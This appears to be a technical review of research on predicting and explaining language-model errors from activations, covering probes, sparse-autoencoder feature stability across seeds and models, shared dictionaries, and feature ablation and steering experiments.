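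The bias can't fully explain away privileged knowledge, because it arises only if the reader's activations contain a private signal about the reader. But it makes the size of any one model's advantage uncertain. Giving both probes the reader's actual result on each question as an extra input, in training and testing, might fix this. Any signal in the reader's activations about its own success would then be redundant, and any remaining advantage would be easier to attribute to the tested model's activations.

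### Recall as the likely source

The contrast between facts and mathematics may arise because factual recall depends on what a model memorised in training. Two models of similar size may have memorised different facts, such as who directed an obscure film. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which is available to every model. The pattern across layers fits this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage of using a model's own activations was near zero in the early layers, became reliable around layers 10 to 15 and kept growing towards the end.

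Much of the signal also comes from the names and topics in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its named entities and nouns and trained new probes on the tested models' activations for this shortened text. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. On GSM1K they fell to chance, because nouns such as "savings account" reveal little about how hard a calculation is.

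SAE features for this kind of recall exist. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and looked for features that separated the two groups for all four entity types.

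The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The features for unknown entities were active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Raising such a feature's activation made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question in a test set about unknown entities. The feature therefore influences refusals, but this doesn't show that it causes wrong answers.

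A reader model may have features of the same kind, but they reflect what the reader can recall. Suppose the tested model can recall facts about a minor footballer and the reader can't. The reader's feature for unknown entities would wrongly predict a failure, while the tested model's own feature would not. The two features would agree on someone as famous as LeBron James, so the difference would mostly disappear on a full test set. Ashuach and colleagues didn't examine SAE features, so linking these features to their result is an inference.

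Features for known entities would also miss some factual failures. Such a feature can be active for a famous player even when the model gives the wrong birthplace. Chi and colleagues' result suggests that in these cases the model's activations may not predict the error.

### Prediction from the probabilities of the prompt

A model's response to a question can also be measured without its activations. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) used the probabilities the tested model assigned to the words of the prompt. A model may be more likely to misinterpret a phrase if it assigns that phrase low probability. They computed measures of surprise and uncertainty for each token and trained small classifiers to predict errors from them. Their tests covered idioms, metaphors and metonymy, such as "Washington" for the US government.

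The results varied with model size. For Llama 3.1 8B on idioms, a small neural network using three simple baseline measures, such as average probability, detected no errors. Using the new measures over the whole sentence, the same kind of network reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 41 out of 100. Adding measures for the idiom itself and the words around it raised the score to 50, but someone has to mark the idiom first. For Qwen2.5 14B, the corresponding scores were only 6 and 28.

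Some of the high scores for small models mean little. On one metonymy dataset, nearly every method, including the baselines, scored 98.9 for Llama 3.2 1B. A classifier that always predicts failure could get this score if the model failed almost every time. Mi and colleagues also didn't test whether another model's probabilities would work as well, so their study supports using input probabilities but doesn't show that the probabilities must come from the tested model.

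### Readers with access to the finished response

Readers get their best results in an easier setting, where they process the tested model's response as well as the prompt. The task is usually to detect hallucinations, here meaning statements that a given source text doesn't support, so the text contains everything needed to judge the response.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained a linear probe to detect hallucinations from the activations of a model reading a summary or story, taken at the final full stop. With Gemma 2 9B as the reader, the probe's F1 scores were 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries. Its F1 score was 0.75 on short stories whose last sentence contradicted the beginning, such as a bald character going for a haircut. But OpenAI models had written the hallucinations on request, so the probe may have learned to recognise sentences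 written to mislead. On unrelated text, the probe's outputs were lowest for repetitive passages, so it may also partly measure repetition.

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) tested the idea on mistakes that models had made on their own. It used RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people marked unsupported statements in responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The probe averages a reader model's middle-layer activations over the response, reduces them to 512 dimensions and applies logistic regression. After training on 15,090 responses, it had a test-set AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 across four readers. The readers ranged from 3B to 14B parameters, and size made little difference.

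These figures pool responses from all six models, which makes the task easier. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its responses and Mistral in 56%, so a probe could raise its score by identifying which model wrote a response. When Rathmayr and colleagues scored each model separately with the 14B reader, the AUROC ranged from 0.811 for GPT-4 to 0.916 for Llama 2 13B, averaging 0.857. Leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02, so the probe seems to work for models it wasn't trained on, at least similar ones from 2023.

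The readers had to process the response to predict failures. With activations from the last token before the response, when they had processed only the passages and the question, all four had an AUROC of only about 0.52. Ashuach and colleagues' readers predicted factual errors fairly well from the question alone. The two results are consistent because all six models in RAGTruth answered the same prompts with very different success rates, so the prompt could not identify which responses would fail.

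Activations also predicted unsupported content better than the readers' own answers did. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four readers directly whether part of a response was unsupported, their answers had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. The study used one simple prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on the activations of the models that wrote the responses, though they could have for four of the six. That is the comparison that matters here, and published results for other methods are a poor substitute. They report an AUROC of 0.824 on Llama 2 13B's responses for ReDeEP, which uses the writing model's internal states, well below their probe's 0.916. But *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) lists ReDeEP at 0.733 or 0.746 on RAGTruth, depending on the version.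 ReDeEP also computes two hand-designed scores, whereas the probe learned from thousands of labelled responses.

Singh and colleagues tested seven readers with 0.5B to 9B parameters and got AUROCs between 0.814 and 0.837. Size again had little effect. Their classifier used measures such as how much the answer's tokens attend to the source. It also used the score of a separate hallucination detector, so the result doesn't isolate what a reader's activations contribute.

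In a review of hallucination detection, Belikova and Rykov (2026, *Mycelium*) warn against treating access to a model that only reads a text as equivalent to access to the model that wrote it, because the two provide different signals.

### A looped model against text classifiers

If the response is available, even the activations of another model reading it may be unnecessary. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared a model's own activations with classifiers that process only its text. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6B parameters and is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin gave it logic puzzles and kept only attempts in which it had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

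A probe on the model's activations over the prompt and those 48 tokens predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. DeBERTa, a text model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same prompts and opening tokens, reached 0.770, which is not measurably different from the probe's score. Another fine-tuned text model reached only 0.552, so performance depends heavily on the choice of classifier.

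The tie on this first set of puzzles also depended on which answer was used to label each attempt. The model often kept writing after it had answered, and Kirin's labels used the last answer given. When he relabelled the attempts by their first answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On a second set, which used the first answer from the start, the two scored about the same again.

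Difficulty explains part of these scores, since some puzzles need longer proofs. On the second set, token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as proof depth, together gave an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the activations. To rule out difficulty, Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle. The probe gave the correct attempt the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, and DeBERTa did so in 72%. The disagreement subset used by Ashuach and colleagues similarly holds the question constant, but it compares different models rather than different attempts.

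Kirin then examined what the probe was detecting. In most pairs from the second set, the incorrect attempt stated its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. It seems to have detected mainly that the model was going to answer early, which the opening words also showed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, answer timing hardly differed between correct and incorrect attempts, and the probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs, no better than chance.

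## Do dictionaries from different models lead to the same explanation?

Two models' activations can predict failures equally well and still lead to different explanations, because an accurate prediction doesn't reveal which property it relies on. To compare explanations, an analyst has to search the same failures twice, once with the tested model's own features and once with reader features. Bohacek and colleagues made what is probably the most direct comparison available, running both searches for Llama 3.1 8B as a robustness check on Competency Gaps, their method for finding features associated with low scores.

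### Llama's results with two dictionaries

Both runs used the same benchmark results from Llama and differed only in their features. The first run took features from Llama's own activations, using an SAE at layer 19. The second took them from Gemma 2 2B's activations on the same prompts, using an SAE at layer 20. The researchers chose layer 20 to be at a similar depth, but Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 26, so Gemma's SAE is proportionally later.

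Bohacek and colleagues give eight examples of features that correspond. Performance is the score used to find model gaps, and coverage measures how active a feature is on the benchmarks:

| Ranking | Llama feature | Gemma feature |
|---|---|---|
| Best performance | Legal reasoning in multiple-choice questions | Legal cases and procedure |
| Best performance | Code that adds JavaScript to web pages | Code constructs or reserved keywords |
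| Worst performance | Notation for differentiation | Numerical values, counts or measurements |
| Worst performance | Explaining time requirements and duration | Dates and numeric sequences |
| Best coverage | Start of a new conversation or topic | Start of a document |
| Best coverage | Step-by-step mathematical explanations | Calculations with derivatives and factors |
| Worst coverage | Checking factual accuracy and consistency | Correctness and accuracy of answers |
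| Worst coverage | How the assistant handles information | Instructions or operational processes |

The paper describes the agreement as thematic rather than feature by feature, because the two SAEs divide the same subjects at different levels of detail. It reports that Llama's dictionary is 2.8 times the size of Gemma's. The full dictionaries differ by a factor of four, so the 2.8 figure probably reflects the roughly 45,000 Llama features the paper counts elsewhere.

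### How much does the agreement show?

The two dictionaries also produced score distributions with similar shapes and medians. The distributions would probably have been similar whatever the features meant, because every score is a weighted average of the same Llama results. A feature from any dictionary that is equally active on 100 random MATH problems will score close to Llama's overall accuracy on MATH.

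The matching labels are better evidence, but they are selected examples, and matches are easy to find among tens of thousands of features. Bohacek and colleagues don't report how many of Llama's worst features had a counterpart among Gemma's worst, or how many would have had one among Gemma features picked at random.

Some of the paired features also match only loosely. Llama's differentiation feature would lead an analyst to write calculus problems, while Gemma's feature for numerical values would probably lead to problems about quantities. Gemma's dictionary has a feature for derivatives, but it appears only as an example of good coverage. If that feature's performance score was not low, the two dictionaries give conflicting results on calculus.

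Benchmark difficulty could also explain some of the agreement. Features for mathematical notation and for numbers are presumably both most active on mathematics benchmarks, so features from different dictionaries could pick out the same prompts from a hard benchmark without giving the same explanation for why Llama fails on them.

### Two SAEs trained on the same model

Dictionaries can disagree even when they come from the same model. An SAE starts training from random weights, and a different random seed produces a different dictionary from the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect by giving each feature in one SAE a partner in the other, so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner,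 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0.)

Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. If the 20 features most associated with failure were typical of the Llama dictionary, only about six would have a close counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed. Adding more seeds increased the share of features with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

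Features without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activation well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a label about characters inside longer words. If a model often failed on such citations, a search with the first SAE could reveal this directly, while the second might not.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results in a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappears in another run. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time, although they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning that they reappeared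 in at most 5%.

The stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction. Removing them also harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to track surface details, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

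This suggests that a failure search will usually find broad themes, such as dates or legal reasoning, regardless of the SAE's training seed. A failure triggered by a word fragment or an odd punctuation mark may show up with one SAE but not with another.

Unstable features differ individually between runs, but as a group they cover much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by building artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs. Many sets of directions can describe a plane about equally well, and the seed affects which set an SAE learns. An analyst who scores features one at a time could therefore get different results from two SAEs that capture the same information.

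Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Of the designs tested on GPT-2, SAEs with the original penalty on total activation were the most stable. At a similar number of active features, 81% of their features were stable and 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK SAEs. However, they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some features still got high-scoring labels, but few reappeared with another seed. Plausible labels therefore don't show that a dictionary reflects anything the model has learned.

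The Llama comparison could use the same control, with an untrained Gemma as the reader. The untrained model's activations would still depend on the words in the prompt. If features for numbers and dates again had the lowest scores, the original agreement could come from the words alone, so it would be weak evidence that Llama and Gemma represent the prompts similarly.

### Does more training data help?

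More data does make dictionaries more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used the same strict definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens:

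| Training tokens | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

With 25 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference SAE's, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well without having reproducible features. In one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the small-data SAE was labeled as medical topics, while the matching reference feature was labeled as mathematical expressions and code.

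These figures may overstate how well the features would match across seeds. In two of the three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights.

More training data doesn't remove the effect of the seed either. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data and on all of it converge on the same features as the data grow, provided, among other conditions, that only one set of features, ignoring order, gives the best solution. The proof doesn't apply if many sets fit equally well, as may happen when features lie in a plane.

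The disagreement between SAEs trained on the same model is the baseline for comparing models. If a second Llama SAE, trained with a new seed, reproduced 12 of the 20 worst themes and Gemma's SAE reproduced 11, almost none of the disagreement would come from the change of model. Bohacek and colleagues did not include a second SAE for Llama, so their comparison can't show how much of the mismatch arises because Gemma is a different model.

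### Do different models learn the same features?

Features from different models are harder to match because their directions lie in different spaces. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features that were active on the same tokens, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. Their main measure averages the correlations between the directions along which the two sets line up best. This average was 0.70 for middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and 0.009 for random pairs.

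This result covers only the pairs left after filtering, typically about 20%. The researchers removed features mostly active on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% of pairs remained, and the measure was 0.3. The similarity is therefore real but partial, and some of the mismatch must come from the SAEs themselves.

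Features for some subjects match better across models than features for others. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, features for words about time scored 0.46, against 0.06 for random pairings, while features for countries did not differ significantly from chance. The result for time fits the agreement on dates and durations in the Llama comparison. But Lan and colleagues tested only models with the same tokenizer, so they did not compare Llama with Gemma.

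A failure search can avoid the tokenizer problem because it pools activations over whole prompts. An analyst could correlate every Llama feature with every Gemma feature across prompts and pair the ones that rise and fall together. If Gemma's feature is exactly $k$ times as active as Llama's on every prompt, the two have the same Competency Gaps score:

$$\frac{\sum_i k\,a_i\,s_i}{\sum_i k\,a_i} = \frac{\sum_i a_i\,s_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

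Here, $a_i$ is the Llama feature's activation on prompt $i$ and $s_i$ is Llama's result. The analyst could then count how many of Llama's lowest-scoring features have a close partner in Gemma. Features without a close partner may be what Llama's own dictionary adds, provided they reappear in a second Llama SAE.

### Training one dictionary for several models

Instead of matching dictionaries afterwards, researchers can train a single one on several models. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same numbered list of features. At each training step, the method picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ into feature activations $Z^{(i)}$, and uses these to reconstruct the activations of all $M$ models on the same input:

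$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z^{(i)} D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F$$

The matrix $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder for model $j$. The error stays low only if feature 500 carries similar information whichever model's activations are the input.

Thasarathan and colleagues tested this on three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier, with 6,144 features. Over 1,000 features were about equally active in all three models. A second group was active mostly in two of the three, and few features were specific to one model. The features that contributed most to the reconstruction tended to be active in all three models on the same parts of an image.

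Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the features had a counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on that model alone. The researchers take this low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. That could be right, but two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds would also overlap only partly, and the study has no such baseline.

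Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, went a step further. In a Universal SAE, feature 500 still has a separate decoder direction in each model. A related method, SPARC, makes the models use the same active features but also keeps separate directions. The gated bottleneck method instead projects all models' activations to the same number of dimensions and passes them through one encoder. A learned gate $g$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, then divides the feature activations $z_i$ of model $i$ between a shared dictionary and a private one:

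$$\hat{a}_i = (g \odot z_i)\,D^{\text{shared}} + \big((1-g) \odot z_i\big)\,D_i^{\text{private}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing the activations on its own and penalises differences between models in how active the shared features are.

Zhu and Luo report how much of the variance in the activations each method explains, again on vision models:

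| Method | All features, same model | Cross-model or shared only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.71 | |
| Universal SAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gated bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The last column mixes two tests. For Universal SAEs and SPARC, it shows how well one model's features reconstruct another model's activations. For the gated bottleneck, it shows how well a model's own features reconstruct its activations through the shared dictionary, which is easier. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the measures correspond only approximately, so 0.54 is not clear evidence of better transfer between models. Their stronger evidence comes from a search task, in which shared features from one model retrieved the matching image from another model's features far more often than private features or the original projected activations did.

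### Does a shared dictionary keep what is peculiar to one model?

Joint training tends to favour features that the models share, and this bias grows with the number of models. Suppose a Universal SAE for three models has room for one more active feature. A shared feature would reduce the error by 2 for each model, and a feature specific to the tested model would reduce it by 5 for that model alone. Training favours the shared feature because it reduces the total error by 6 rather than 5, even though the specific feature is more than twice as useful for describing the tested model.

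Features specific to one model don't always disappear. Thasarathan and colleagues found some that were active only for DINOv2, including features for converging perspective lines and tilted views. SPARC requires the models to use the same features, so it probably leaves less room for model-specific ones.

A private dictionary can hold features specific to one model, but it may not capture all of them. In the gated bottleneck results, the shared dictionary explains 0.17 less of the variance than a separate SAE, and adding the private dictionaries recovers only 0.06 of this. Explained variance is also a poor guide to which features matter for failures, because a rarely active feature adds little to it but could still account for many wrong answers.

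The private part was much larger when Zhu and Luo added CLIP, which was not in the original training. They kept the shared dictionary fixed and trained only an input layer and a private dictionary for CLIP. The shared dictionary explained about half of the variance, and adding the private one raised this to 83%. If an analyst added a tested model to an existing shared dictionary this way, the shared features alone could leave out much of what the model represents.

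Neither method has been tested on language models in these studies, but crosscoders have. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but learns one set of features for two or more models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to a Qwen and a Llama model, and modifies the standard design to better find features exclusive to one model. One version, which reserves 5% of the dictionary for such features, found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and a Llama feature that controls claims of American exceptionalism. A shared dictionary can therefore keep some features specific to one language model, at least when its design reserves space for them. The paper compares the models' general behaviour and does not use the features to explain wrong answers.

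Even a dictionary that kept every model-specific feature would not isolate every model-specific failure. For example, Llama and Gemma could both have a negation feature that is active on the same prompts, but only Llama answers wrongly because its later layers make little use of the feature. The feature would belong in the shared part of the dictionary, even though the failure is specific to Llama. An analyst would have to compare the models' answers as well as their features to discover this.

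## Does a feature of the tested model show what caused the failure?

A feature that is more active on failed prompts may cause the failures, or it may only accompany them. If the feature comes from the tested model, an analyst can change it, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. Reader features can't be tested this way, because the tested model never uses the reader's activations. Being able to run this test is probably the best argument for decomposing the tested model's activations, but such experiments have so far repaired few failures.

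A common edit moves the activation vector $r$ along the feature's decoder direction $d$:

$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d$$

$a$ is the feature's activation on a token, and $\tau$ is the value the analyst wants it to have. Setting $\tau = 0$ ablates the feature, while setting $\tau$ above $a$ steers the model towards whatever the feature represents. If a feature causes failures, ablating it should repair some of them, and raising it should cause failures on prompts the model normally gets right. Any edit can flip a few answers just by disturbing the model, so the results mean little unless they are compared with the same edits to random features.

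### A feature labelled "cryptographic keys"

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, published in May 2026, tested GPT-2 small on a simple task. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". A program wrote 300 such prompts, picking the names, the place and one of eight objects at random. GPT-2 got 239 right and 61 wrong.

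The audit averaged each of 24,576 features over the last three tokens of the prompt and compared failed prompts with correct ones. After a strict correction for multiple tests, 146 features differed significantly. Feature 17,491 differed most, with a mean activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on correct ones. Its label, which scored 96 out of 100, was about cryptographic keys.

The feature was active on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys" and on essentially no others, though none of the prompts was about cryptography. GPT-2 failed 42 of these 45 (93.3%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). One plausible but unproven explanation is that "keys" activates the wrong meaning of the word, which disrupts the task.

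The audit tested this explanation by ablating the feature on every token of the 45 prompts. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt.

The feature also added little as a predictor. A classifier trained on the undecomposed activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the 100 best features and 0.839 for feature 17,491 alone. A classifier based only on whether the prompt contained "the keys" would have scored 0.838, so the feature predicted failure hardly better than the phrase did.

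Finally, the audit kept the same SAE and generated new sets of prompts with other random seeds. Across five sets, GPT-2 failed on 75.0% to 93.3% of the prompts with "the keys", but feature 17,491 came first in only one set. The features that came first in the other sets had originally ranked second, third and fifth, with almost the same effect size. Several features probably tracked the same phrase, and small changes in the prompts determined which one ranked highest.

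The finding that held up is that the choice of object strongly affects GPT-2's success, which concerns the text rather than the feature. The program picked the objects at random, so comparing them works much like a randomised experiment. A reader with a feature for the word "keys" could have led to the same finding, and so could a table of failure rates by object.

The audit doesn't establish why this phrase causes trouble. It may be because "the keys to" is often followed by a thing, as in "the keys to the house". The scoring required the first word of the continuation to be the right name, so "the" would count as a failure. Reading the 42 wrong continuations would show whether this happened.

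### Filtering out the effects of format

A single troublesome phrase is easy to spot in 300 short prompts, but larger datasets contain many less obvious patterns. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues tried to remove features that reflect such patterns before testing the rest for a causal effect. They tested Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets.

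A feature might predict errors only because it responds to a particular layout or to the letter of the correct answer. To check for this, they presented each question in three layouts and with its answers in different orders. They then measured how much each feature depended on the correct letter, the layout, the order of the answers, and the topic or wording. They excluded any feature that ranked in the top 20% on any of these measures.

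This filter and further requirements, such as evidence from at least two datasets, left 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. From the 300 best predictors among them, the researchers chose 55 whose decoder directions seemed likely to affect the choice between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

They measured the effect of each edit on the margin between these two answers:

$$m = \text{logit}_{\text{correct}} - \text{logit}_{\text{strongest wrong}}$$

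The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. The researchers edited one feature at a time, on prompts where it was especially active. They tried five edits, which set the feature to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They also edited random features that were active on the test prompts. The table includes a baseline called HalluSAE, which they applied only to the last token:

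| | Chosen features | Random features | HalluSAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Edits to the question or answer options** | | | |
| Average size of margin shift | 0.187 | 0.146 | |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.189% | 0.058% | |
| Correct answers broken | 0.158% | 0.089% | |
| **Edits to the last token** | | | |
| Average size of margin shift | 0.154 | 0.237 | 1.760 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0.159% | 0.347% | 0.332% |
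| Correct answers broken | 0.723% | 0.462% | 0.420% |

Editing the chosen features on the question and answer options shifted the margin more than editing random ones, and corrected about three times as many wrong answers. But only 35 of over 41,000 edits corrected a wrong answer, and 36 made a correct answer wrong. On the last token, editing the chosen features shifted the margin less than editing random ones.

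The advantage in corrections also depends on how one counts them. Each combination of feature and prompt appears five times, once for each edit, and several edits may correct the same answer. Counting each combination once gives 14 corrections for the chosen features (roughly 0.38% of the combinations where the model was initially wrong) and 8 for the random ones (roughly 0.29%). After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edits and other differences, the advantage in margin shifts remained clear only for edits to the answer options.

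The models' confidence helps explain why so few answers changed. In more than nine out of ten errors, the model gave the strongest wrong letter a probability of at least 0.70. The correct letter then had a probability of at most 0.30, so the margin was at most $\ln(0.30/0.70) \approx -0.85$. Correcting such an answer requires raising the margin by at least 0.85, over four times the average shift from the chosen features.

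The direction of the shifts was unreliable too. If a feature caused errors, ablating it should help whether the options read "A." or "(A)". But the chosen features were not measurably better than random ones at shifting the margin in the same direction across layouts or answer orders. Raising a feature step by step increased the shift each time for only 52% of the combinations of feature and prompt.

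Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations from SAE features, to their models. Its features predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.775, not much better than the 0.761 for random features. They shifted the margin more than ten times as much as the chosen features did, yet didn't correct measurably more answers. A margin shift of 1.76 is large enough to correct many mistakes, but the correct letter's probability changed by only about half a percentage point on average, so most of the large shifts probably occurred where the model was almost certain of its answer.

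Of the 711 HalluSAE features that the classifier used, 95.5% failed the format filter in every setting where they were selected. But the filter is strict enough that about 59% of all features would fail it in any one setting if its four measures were independent. HalluSAE's features still look unusually dependent on format or topic, but failing the filter doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to the errors.

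### Repairs that break other answers

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to repair Python programs written by Gemma 2 2B. They found a feature that was active more often on prompts where the model went on to write correct code, and steered the model towards it. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs but broke 14.66% of the correct ones. These percentages are consistent with fixing 11 of 272 wrong programs and breaking 17 of 116 correct ones, a net loss of six correct programs. Repairs were significantly more frequent than without steering.

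They also edited the model's weights so that it could no longer write along a chosen feature's direction. Blocking the feature linked to correct code broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature. Blocking a feature linked to wrong code repaired only 2.2% of the wrong programs. This makes sense if a correct program needs many things to go right, because removing one of them can ruin the program, while removing one sign of trouble doesn't supply what was missing.

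In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5 7B recognised patients who needed urgent help. It missed 79 of 144 such cases. A probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, so the researchers concluded that the model had the knowledge but didn't act on it. They then set the 20 SAE features most associated with urgent cases to their average values on the cases the model had detected. This corrected none of the 79 misses and caused no new misses among the 65 detected cases.

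The experiment provides little evidence about SAE features in general, because this SAE was poor. The researchers trained it on 62,662 tokens, about 1% of the smallest training set that Ghosh and colleagues used in their study of data and stability. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. Editing random features changed nothing either, so the method may have been unable to affect the answers whichever features it used.

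The gap between knowledge and action is also smaller than it looks. The researchers searched responses for keywords, and a better search raised the detection rate from 45% to 73%, which implies that the first search wrongly counted about half of the 79 misses. The probe's score may partly reflect where the cases came from. A physician had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Predicting urgency from the source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.83.

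Steering along a direction in the undecomposed activations worked better. Basu and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed cases and added a large multiple of it. This corrected 19 misses but caused 4 new ones. They appear to have computed the direction from the same cases they tried to correct, so steering could work less well on new ones.

### An early repair: 9.8 and 9.11

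The best-known repair involved switching off neurons rather than SAE features. In October 2024, the nonprofit lab Transluce released Monitor, a tool that labels a model's neurons and lets users switch them off. The researchers used it to study why Llama 3.1 8B often said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Some of the active neurons had labels about Bible verses or the September 11 attacks, and the model could answer correctly when the researchers switched such neurons off. This suggested that the model was treating the numbers as verses or dates, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. Steinhardt's NeurIPS talk that December, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, included the error among the puzzling behaviours that Monitor had helped to explain.

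Later work complicates that explanation. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the same mistake in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model was always wrong when the prompt used a question-and-answer format but always right with a simpler format. Steering eight neurons that were more active in the failing format never fixed the answer. These were different neurons from Transluce's, so the experiment was not a replication of Monitor's result.

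Sandoval repaired the error by copying the output of the attention heads at layer 10 from a run in the working format. But this requires a prompt that already produces the correct answer, and the repair may work in very few cases. Of five pairs of numbers, only two caused errors in the question-and-answer format, and the repair worked for one of them. The 1,000 repeated trials add little evidence, because the model ran without random sampling and should give the same output each time. The paper is also inconsistent about which format works, since its appendix lists a question-and-answer prompt as the successful one.

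*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead attributes such mistakes to tokenisation, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". The model then compares 11 with 9 and decides that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This can't fully explain Sandoval's results, where the same numbers led to different answers in different formats. Llama also correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, although comparing the last tokens would give the wrong answer there too. So an intervention may have corrected the answer in 2024, but it did not show why the model got it wrong.

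### What a failed ablation rules out

The failed ablation in GPT-2 shows only that removing this one feature at layer 8 isn't enough to repair the failures. It doesn't rule out a role for the model's activations, since the word "keys" can affect the output only through them. The cause could involve several features, or the damage could have happened in an earlier layer, as the audit acknowledges.

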